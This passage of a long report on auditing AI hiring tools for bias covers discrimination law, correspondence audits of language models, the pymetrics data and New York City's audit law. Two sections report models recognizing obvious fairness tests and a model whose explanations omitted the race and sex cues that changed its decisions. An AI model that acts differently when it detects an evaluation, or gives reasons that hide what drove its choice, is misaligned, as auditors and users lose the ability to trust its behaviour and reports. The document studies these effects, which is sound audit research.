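European discrimination law already applies to these systems. It prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts judge the size of a disadvantage case by case. Auditors often lack data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law strictly protects. The July amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which should make group comparisons easier.

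Where a rule does name a measure for comparing results, it names selection rates.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Measure it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Guidelines (US employment) | EEOC is seeking to rescind them | Impact ratio of 0.8, qualified by statistical and practical significance |
| Title VII (US employment) | Three-step procedure remains in the statute | None |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Impact ratio, with no pass mark |
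| Regulation B (US credit) | Effects test removed; lawsuit pending | None, before or after the change |
| Fair Housing Act (US home loans) | Disparate impact claims still available | None |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | None in its notice, record-keeping and review duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Due to start on 2 December 2027 for hiring, education and credit | None; the developer chooses and documents its metrics |

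## Experiments with invented applicants given to language models

A low impact ratio shows that a group does worse, but not whether an employer treated its members differently because of their group. Auditors can test for such disparate treatment with invented applicants. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually the name, and compare the responses. They don't need outcome records or estimates of anyone's race, because they write the qualifications and assign the names themselves.

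Economists developed experiments with invented applicants to test human employers. Researchers now run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking a model whether to interview the applicant.

### The human baseline

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned names at random, so the same résumé could carry the name Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but two actors are never identical, and these actors knew the purpose of the study.

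Résumés with white-sounding names got about one callback per 10 applications, and those with Black-sounding names got about one per 15, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white-sounding names and by less for Black-sounding names.

The best recent baseline comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large US firms. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, half with distinctively Black names. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, so these employers as a group would pass the four-fifths rule. But the z-test from the lending example gives a value of about 7, so the gap is very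 unlikely to be due to chance.

Discrimination varied widely between firms. The 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one of them. Men and women had equal contact rates overall because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

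### What a pair of identical applications can test

A correspondence audit tests whether a decision stays the same when only the group cue changes and everything else, including schooling and test scores, stays fixed. Counterfactual fairness is a broader requirement because it also accounts for how an applicant's race may have affected their schooling and test scores.

A model can pass a correspondence audit and still have a disparate impact. Suppose a model ignores names but shortlists 50% of applicants without gaps in their work history and 10% of those with gaps. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have no gaps, the model shortlists 34% of A and 26% of B, an impact ratio of 0.76. Changing the names would never change a decision, so the audit would find no difference in treatment. Under Title VII, the employer might still have to show that gaps in a work history matter for the job.

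The experiment by Kline and colleagues has a similar limitation. Some employers required a personality test, and the researchers made sure that every invented applicant passed, so the results cannot show whether those tests rejected more real applicants from one group than another. The researchers also point out that such audits can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants with different qualifications.

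### Fourteen models and a reversal

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this design to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US firms and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The model saw one profile at a time, along with the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, but no job description.

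Only pairs in which the two profiles get different answers affect the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white name gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black name does. With n pairs in total,

gap in callback rates = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If names made no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal:

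χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 on McNemar's test is statistically significant. The test is much more sensitive than the z-test for selection rates because it removes differences between jobs and résumés. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, b was 193 and c was 354, a gap of only 0.67 percentage points in favour of Black names. McNemar's test gives 47, far above 3.84, while the z-test gives about 1.5, below its threshold of 1.96.

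The results for all the models are below, ordered by race gap from most favourable to white names to most favourable to Black names.

| Model | Callback rate (race test) | Pairs with different answers (race test) | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 5.8% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 7.4% | Not significant | Not significant |
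| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 11.7% | Not significant | 0.68 for women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 3.7% | Not significant | 0.53 for women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 9.5% | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 8.1% | 0.37 for Black names | Not significant |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 6.9% | 0.40 for Black names | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 3.8% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
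| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 2.3% | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 4.1% | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 9.2% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 5.6% | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 5.9% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |

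GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from before 2024, and the only one that favoured white names or men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, but the results for two of them, Gemini and Grok, lose significance after a correction for testing so many models. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model, and ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo as more biased than human employers because they put the gap in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues at 1.6 points. The published figure is 2.1, so the two gaps are equal in percentage points, but they differ in proportion. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of profiles, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, though it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than white ones. Claude 3 Haiku approved about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79, which is the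 only result in the table that would fail the four-fifths rule.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave acceptably first pushed them past neutrality and then back towards it. OpenAI's models fit that sequence, going from favouring white names to favouring Black names to showing no significant gap. The other models fit it less well, since Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1, both from 2026, have two of the larger gaps in favour of Black names. The study also tested only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole.

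A model with no significant gap can still give different answers when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b did so in 11.7% of pairs, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. It approved so few profiles that almost half of its approvals went to profiles it rejected under the other name. Gemma changed its answer in only 2.3% of pairs, but it has a significant gap because most of those changes went in the same direction. An applicant might reasonably prefer Gemma because its answer is less likely to depend on the name.

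Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models to give the same answer every time, but language models sometimes change their answers even with that setting. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a medical system changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs at ordinary settings. An audit can measure this noise by submitting each profile twice under the same name, but Gao and colleagues did not report doing this. Random noise should not consistently favour one group, so the gaps they found between groups are more informative than their counts of changed answers.

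The callback rates are another reason for caution. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the researchers used the same instructions and built the profiles the same way in both. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The choice of model also affected callback rates far more than the applicant's name did, with rates in the race test ranging from 13% to 91% across models.

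### A planned test in hiring, lending and triage

The format of an audit's questions might also affect the result. A 2026 study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

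Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 invented applications for each of the three fields and gave each application 40 names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women's names against men's, in each field and format. If names had no effect, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so they corrected for multiple tests. None remained significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear.

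Finding no bias is informative only if the audit could have detected bias if it existed. To test whether it could, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. For hiring, the researchers therefore collected more rankings to test whether they could rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study, which was 0.067 positions, or a drop of one place in about one list in fifteen. The new data ruled out any penalty for Black names above 0.052 positions. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067.

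Applicants with Black names received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Each difference would have been statistically significant if Vohra and Ravikiran had run only one test. The data are compatible with a small advantage for Black names, but not with one as large as the 0.090 points in the aid study.

In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate of yes decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found gaps of a point or more in favour of Black names for several models, including Qwen3.5-397B. The results may differ because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is a close call, and there may have been few close calls among the 12 résumés. The larger study used 6,006 advertisements,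 so names had many more chances to affect a decision.

These results are limited in scope. Four of the five models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, names were the only cue, and the study's lending files covered consumer credit but not mortgages. Both teams tested general-purpose models rather than finished hiring products such as the one at issue in the class action against Workday.

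#### When a model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models lists of four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups. Every model gave all four applications the same rank every time. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may mean that the models recognized identical content, rather than that they were free of racial bias.

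To hide the test, the researchers mixed four applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the requests, models described 89% of the obvious lists as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When the models had to choose from several possible purposes, they picked a fairness test for 70% of the disguised lists. They also picked it for 74% of lists in which the applicants' race and sex did not vary, so the multiple-choice question seems to have prompted the answer.

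In the disguised rankings, applicants at the top of the submitted list gained 0.11 positions. This point estimate was about twice the largest one for race or sex, but the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant. An employer could reduce the advantage by submitting each list several times in different orders and averaging the results.

An audit can also create a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran first tested new wording for the instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43. The schedule had accidentally put more of the Black names on weaker applications. The same two groups of applications had already scored 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. The gap disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

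Young and Matthews reached a similar null result in medicine. They gave cases of patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, changing only the patient's race and sex, and none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction. The choice of model mattered much more, as the share of responses giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

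### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions partly because they tested different kinds of system. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested résumé search, in which software turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranks résumés by how closely the lists match. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarizes the results: white names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons, and Black men did worst. The 85% figure does not show how large the advantage was. Because this kind of system ranks résumés and does not answer questions, training a chatbot to answer questions about applicants fairly may not affect it.

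Gaebler and colleagues (2024) asked language models to evaluate applications for teaching jobs. Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the biases they found as moderate but robust. Vohra and Ravikiran list the study among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities. Its findings are therefore closer to the later results of Gao and colleagues than to those of the résumé search experiment from the same year.

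In an experiment with over 360,000 randomized résumés, An and colleagues (2025) found that leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An audit that compares only Black and white names can miss this pattern. If Black men lose two points and Black women gain two, the average race gap is zero. Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and sex, so they could have checked for this pattern, but they reported only the overall gaps.

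An audit can also find bias in opposite directions depending on whether it asks about hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested several older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 real résumés with changed names or pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men. Yet most of the models recommended lower pay for women, by less than 3% overall.

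A tool can also appear fair because it cannot tell good applicants from bad ones. Webster audited eight widely used AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that rates every applicant 8 out of 10 passes any test that changes only the applicants' names, but is useless for hiring. An auditor should therefore include some clearly unqualified applicants.

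### More realistic prompts

Most audits give a model much less information than an employer would. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

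Prompt details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave yes-or-no answers using Meta's company description, the race gaps were 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size.

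The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning. An employer that checks for discrimination by reading a model's explanations could therefore miss it.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to otherwise identical candidates. Scores for women fell when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and scores for non-white candidates fell when it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The profiles stated each candidate's sex or race outright, which real résumés rarely do, and the job titles in the gender test changed along with the wording. These results are a reason to test a tool with an employer's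 own advertisements, but they don't show how much the wording disadvantages real applicants.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then adjusted the activations as the model read a résumé:

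adjusted activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction that separates two groups, v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula moves every applicant's position along u to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The adjustment cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can use this method only with a model whose internal workings it can access, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The method also does little to reduce the disparate impact of criteria that look legitimate, such as gaps in a work history.

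### Cues other than names

Removing names from applications may not hide an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The colleges differ in other ways too, but adjusting the models' activations for race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

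The way a test signals race can change whether a model appears biased. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through first names, African American English, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to be advantaged under at least one cue and disadvantaged under another. Results from a single cue differed from the majority result about a third of the time.

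One reason is that models often fail to pick up the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of users as Black when the prompt said so, but only 9% to 36% when the only cue was a distinctively Black first name, depending on the list of names. A weak cue makes an audit underestimate bias. If the model treats everyone it fails to recognize as Black like a white applicant, then

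measured gap = share of Black names recognized × gap among those recognized

When 36% of names are recognized, a gap of 3 points would appear as about 1 point. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) explains that the same problem affects audits of human employers. It cites research in which adding a distinctively Black surname to a Black first name raised the share of people who perceived the name as Black from 75% to 82.5%. Gao and colleagues used full names, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. This should help, but neither team measured how often the models recognized the names.

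Some cues change more than the user's apparent race, so recognition of race can't fully explain the results. Dialect also changes the wording of the request, and one of the models gave different advice in response to African American English without ever identifying the user as Black. For hiring, the most relevant cues are those in real applications, such as colleges, clubs, addresses and writing style. An auditor can test several and report each result separately.

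### When a person makes the final decision

Many employers have a person check the software's recommendations, but that person may just follow them. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred some racial groups. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models in human resources, reports that people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without the AI.

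Professional experience may not stop recruiters from following unreliable AI recommendations. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters sometimes accepted inconsistent AI recommendations even though they said they distrusted AI.

People seem to choose more fairly when they search for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters searching a database of CVs, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and the results were fairer when people deliberated more.

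An employer could apply this by having reviewers record their own judgment of a résumé before they see the software's recommendation. An auditor could then measure how often reviewers change their minds after seeing it, and for which groups. Without such a record, the auditor couldn't distinguish a reviewer who agrees with the software after careful thought from one who approves whatever it recommends.

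## Records of hiring tools in use: the pymetrics data and New York City's audit law

Experiments with invented applicants can show whether a name changes a model's answer, but auditors need a hiring tool's own records to find out how often it rejects real people from each group. Vendors and employers rarely share these records, but the vendor pymetrics gave its data to Bommasani and colleagues, and since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring tools.

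### How pymetrics scored 4.2 million applications

The pymetrics records run from December 2018 to December 2022. In that time, 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning, trust and willingness to take risks. A model for each role scored how closely an applicant's play resembled that of the employer's current staff, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

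An employer influences its model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples. If it picks its 50 best salespeople and they play the assessment games cautiously, the model will favour cautious applicants, whether or not caution helps people sell.

The models use only game results, so changing the name on an application would not change a score. pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each model before release. Racial gaps can still appear if groups of applicants play differently on average and those differences affect their scores.

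### Pooled results and results for each position

Among applicants who gave their race, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

But people apply for particular jobs, and US employment guidelines call for assessing each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still match. Pooling jobs can also hide a disadvantage that one group faces in every job. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants choose between two jobs.

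| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 200 | 160 (80%) | 600 | 360 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst job | 800 | 320 (40%) | 400 | 112 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 472 (47%) | 0.98 |

Black applicants have much lower acceptance rates for both jobs, and both gaps are statistically significant. The pooled ratio looks excellent only because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which has a higher acceptance rate for every race.

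Pooling can raise a false alarm in the same way. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of analyst applicants, whatever their race. If 800 of the white applicants chose the warehouse job and 800 of the Black applicants chose the analyst job, the pooled rates would be 72% and 48%, a ratio of 0.67.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position where at least 30 applicants had given their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap in selection rates was statistically significant.

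#### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will get some false alarms, even if every model is fair. To limit them, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which starts from each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. They sorted the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest and looked for the last one that met this condition, where k is its place on the list and m is the number of positions:

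p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m

That position and all those above it on the list count as significant. With 772 positions, the limit is 0.000065 for the first and 0.0065 for the hundredth, compared with 0.05 for a single test. The aim is to keep false alarms, on average, to no more than 5% of the gaps that count as significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
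| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

After the correction, 6 of the 46 positions with apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants remain, so chance could explain most of the original 46. For Black applicants, 82 of 136 remain, which is much stronger evidence of a real pattern.

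Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for law enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer. An employer that checks only one model has no multiple comparisons to correct for, but an agency that searched hundreds of positions for the worst one would run the same risk of a false alarm as the researchers.

The choice of comparison group may also inflate the counts slightly. The group with the highest selection rate at a position may be a small one that did well by luck, and the z-test does not correct for the researchers choosing it because its rate was highest.

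#### How many applicants the gaps affected

Nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants went to the 82 positions with adverse impact. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the most selected group's rate, another 11,513 of these applications would have been recommended. For Asian applicants, the equivalent shortfall was 29,320 of about 115,000 applications.

Only 10.6% of the tested positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. This is partly because the significance test detects gaps more easily at positions with many applicants, so the 10.6% probably leaves out some small positions with equally wide gaps.

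Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact found in individual positions. Only architecture and engineering had overall impact ratios below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants), and those ratios were based on ten positions or fewer. In computing and mathematics, 17% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction, compared with 3% in sales, yet both occupations had overall ratios of at least 0.8.

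Sex made much less difference than race. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Both are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, perhaps partly because a comparison among more groups is more likely to include one with a very high selection rate.

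Bommasani and colleagues mention that 7% of positions in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters discriminated against applicants with Black names. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10.6% at pymetrics. Kline and colleagues measured differences in how near-identical applications were treated, while the pymetrics figure measures differences in results for real applicants, who may differ in many ways.

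These results do not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on how well the scores predicted job performance, and they could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost. Many applicants also lived outside the United States. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and London was the most common city in the records. The counts therefore apply an American standard to many jobs that American law may not cover.

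### The vendor's own analysis and an earlier audit

pymetrics' own researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion. Kassir and colleagues (2023), in *AI for hiring in context*, found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. According to Bommasani and colleagues, they reported only results pooled across all positions and employers. The independent team's pooled figures agree with that result, so the dispute is about whether to pool.

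Christo Wilson and colleagues inspected seven pymetrics models for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), which the company funded. Their findings supported the company's claim that it constrained models during training to avoid adverse impact. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli co-wrote the study and also worked on the company's 2023 analysis, so the audit was not fully independent.

The audit's finding does not rule out adverse impact in use. A model with an impact ratio of 0.82 on the vendor's test sample could easily have a ratio of 0.75 among the people who later apply for a particular job, since they may differ from that sample. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not check whether this had happened. A vendor could guard against it by repeating the test on each position's real applicants, which requires asking them for their race.

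### What the missing race data could change

About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics records gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave theirs.

They are probably right about the totals, but the impact ratio at a particular position could be too high or too low. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for a job, and 400 in each group give their race. Among those 800, the model recommends 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If it recommends 50% of the other white applicants and 55% of the other Black applicants, the rates for all applicants are 54% and 51%, and the ratio is 0.94.

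An auditor would therefore want to know why the data are missing. Some applicants decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. Employers also decide whether pymetrics may ask. When an employer refuses, the whole position may drop out of the analysis. This doesn't affect the ratios at other positions, but it makes the tested positions a less reliable guide to the rest, since an employer that expects bad results has a reason to refuse.

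### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

A vendor's models could have an impact ratio of 1 at every position and still repeatedly reject the same people. This risk grows when many employers rely on a few vendors, a situation Bommasani and colleagues call algorithmic monoculture. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue.

At pymetrics, 42 models served positions at more than one company. An applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would automatically be rejected by it at another, although few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More often, applicants faced different models that used the same record of their gameplay. Because pymetrics allowed people to play the games only once every 330 days, one poor session could count against an applicant for most of a year.

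Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. Most applicants applied for far fewer than ten positions. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

Some people would be unlucky every time even if the models had nothing in common. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if each decision were independent. If an applicant's positions have rejection rates r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₖ, then

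chance of rejection from all k positions = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average for pymetrics, and the decisions were independent, someone who applied to four positions would have about a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected from all four. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

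They then ran the same test on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which large US employers screened applicants in their own ways, some with people and some with software. The invented résumés were rarely identical, so they treated résumés as one applicant if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and several other details. The results were close to what they would expect if employers decided independently. Of the applicants with two applications, 58.2% got no callback, against a prediction of 57.7%. Of those with 16 applications, 1.5% got none, against a prediction of 1.2%.

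Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, and real applicants differ. Someone with poor skills may be rejected by ten unconnected employers, and a calculation that assumes independent rejections would underestimate how often that happens. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that don't share a vendor.

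A simulation gives some evidence on whether the rejected applicants were simply weak. pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for everything by the models' standards. But an applicant whom only 52 of the 495 models would recommend has roughly a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all of ten randomly chosen models.

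People don't choose jobs at random, so the researchers also simulated applicants who applied more widely but only to related positions. They counted a position as related if its model had assessed someone who was also assessed by one of the applicant's actual models. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only places an applicant in the pool that a recruiter may look at.

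The researchers could not tell whether the people the models repeatedly rejected would have done the jobs well. If so, employers are losing good workers as well as harming applicants. Either way, discrimination law offers these applicants little help unless the rejections follow a trait such as race, sex or age. Agencies also lack the data to find repeated rejections, because the workforce reports that companies send to the EEOC do not track individuals across employers.

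### What Local Law 144 requires employers to calculate

The pymetrics study depended on one company's willingness to share its data. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* instead makes disclosure a condition of using certain hiring and promotion tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, proposed rules in September 2022 and revised them after public hearings. CIO Dive reported that enforcement began in July 2023.

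According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the annual audit of a tool that selects applicants must include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The employer could still face a claim under discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces.

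Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and then the impact ratio from those shares. This makes audits easier because the auditor doesn't have to find out which cut-offs employers use, but the published ratio may therefore have little to do with who gets an interview.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 85 out of 100, and 150 from group A but 75 from group B do so, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.5. A gap at the median can also disappear at the employer's cut-off. For a typical pymetrics model, the median would be close to the real cut-off, since the average model recommends 58% of applicants. The ratio at the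 median would be a poor guide for a client that interviews only people in pymetrics' "highly recommend" tier.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to pool all of them. An auditor who pooled the pymetrics records this way would publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and would not detect the 82 positions with adverse impact. An employer can also rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

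Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law leaves other important choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out some historical data, from a particular period for example, as long as the published summary discloses the omission.

The city's definition of a covered tool lets employers avoid the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can decide that it doesn't need an audit. Groves and colleagues, whose research Gerchick and colleagues summarize, found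 that industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues (2024) searched employers' websites for their study *Null Compliance* and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool and need not explain its decision, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

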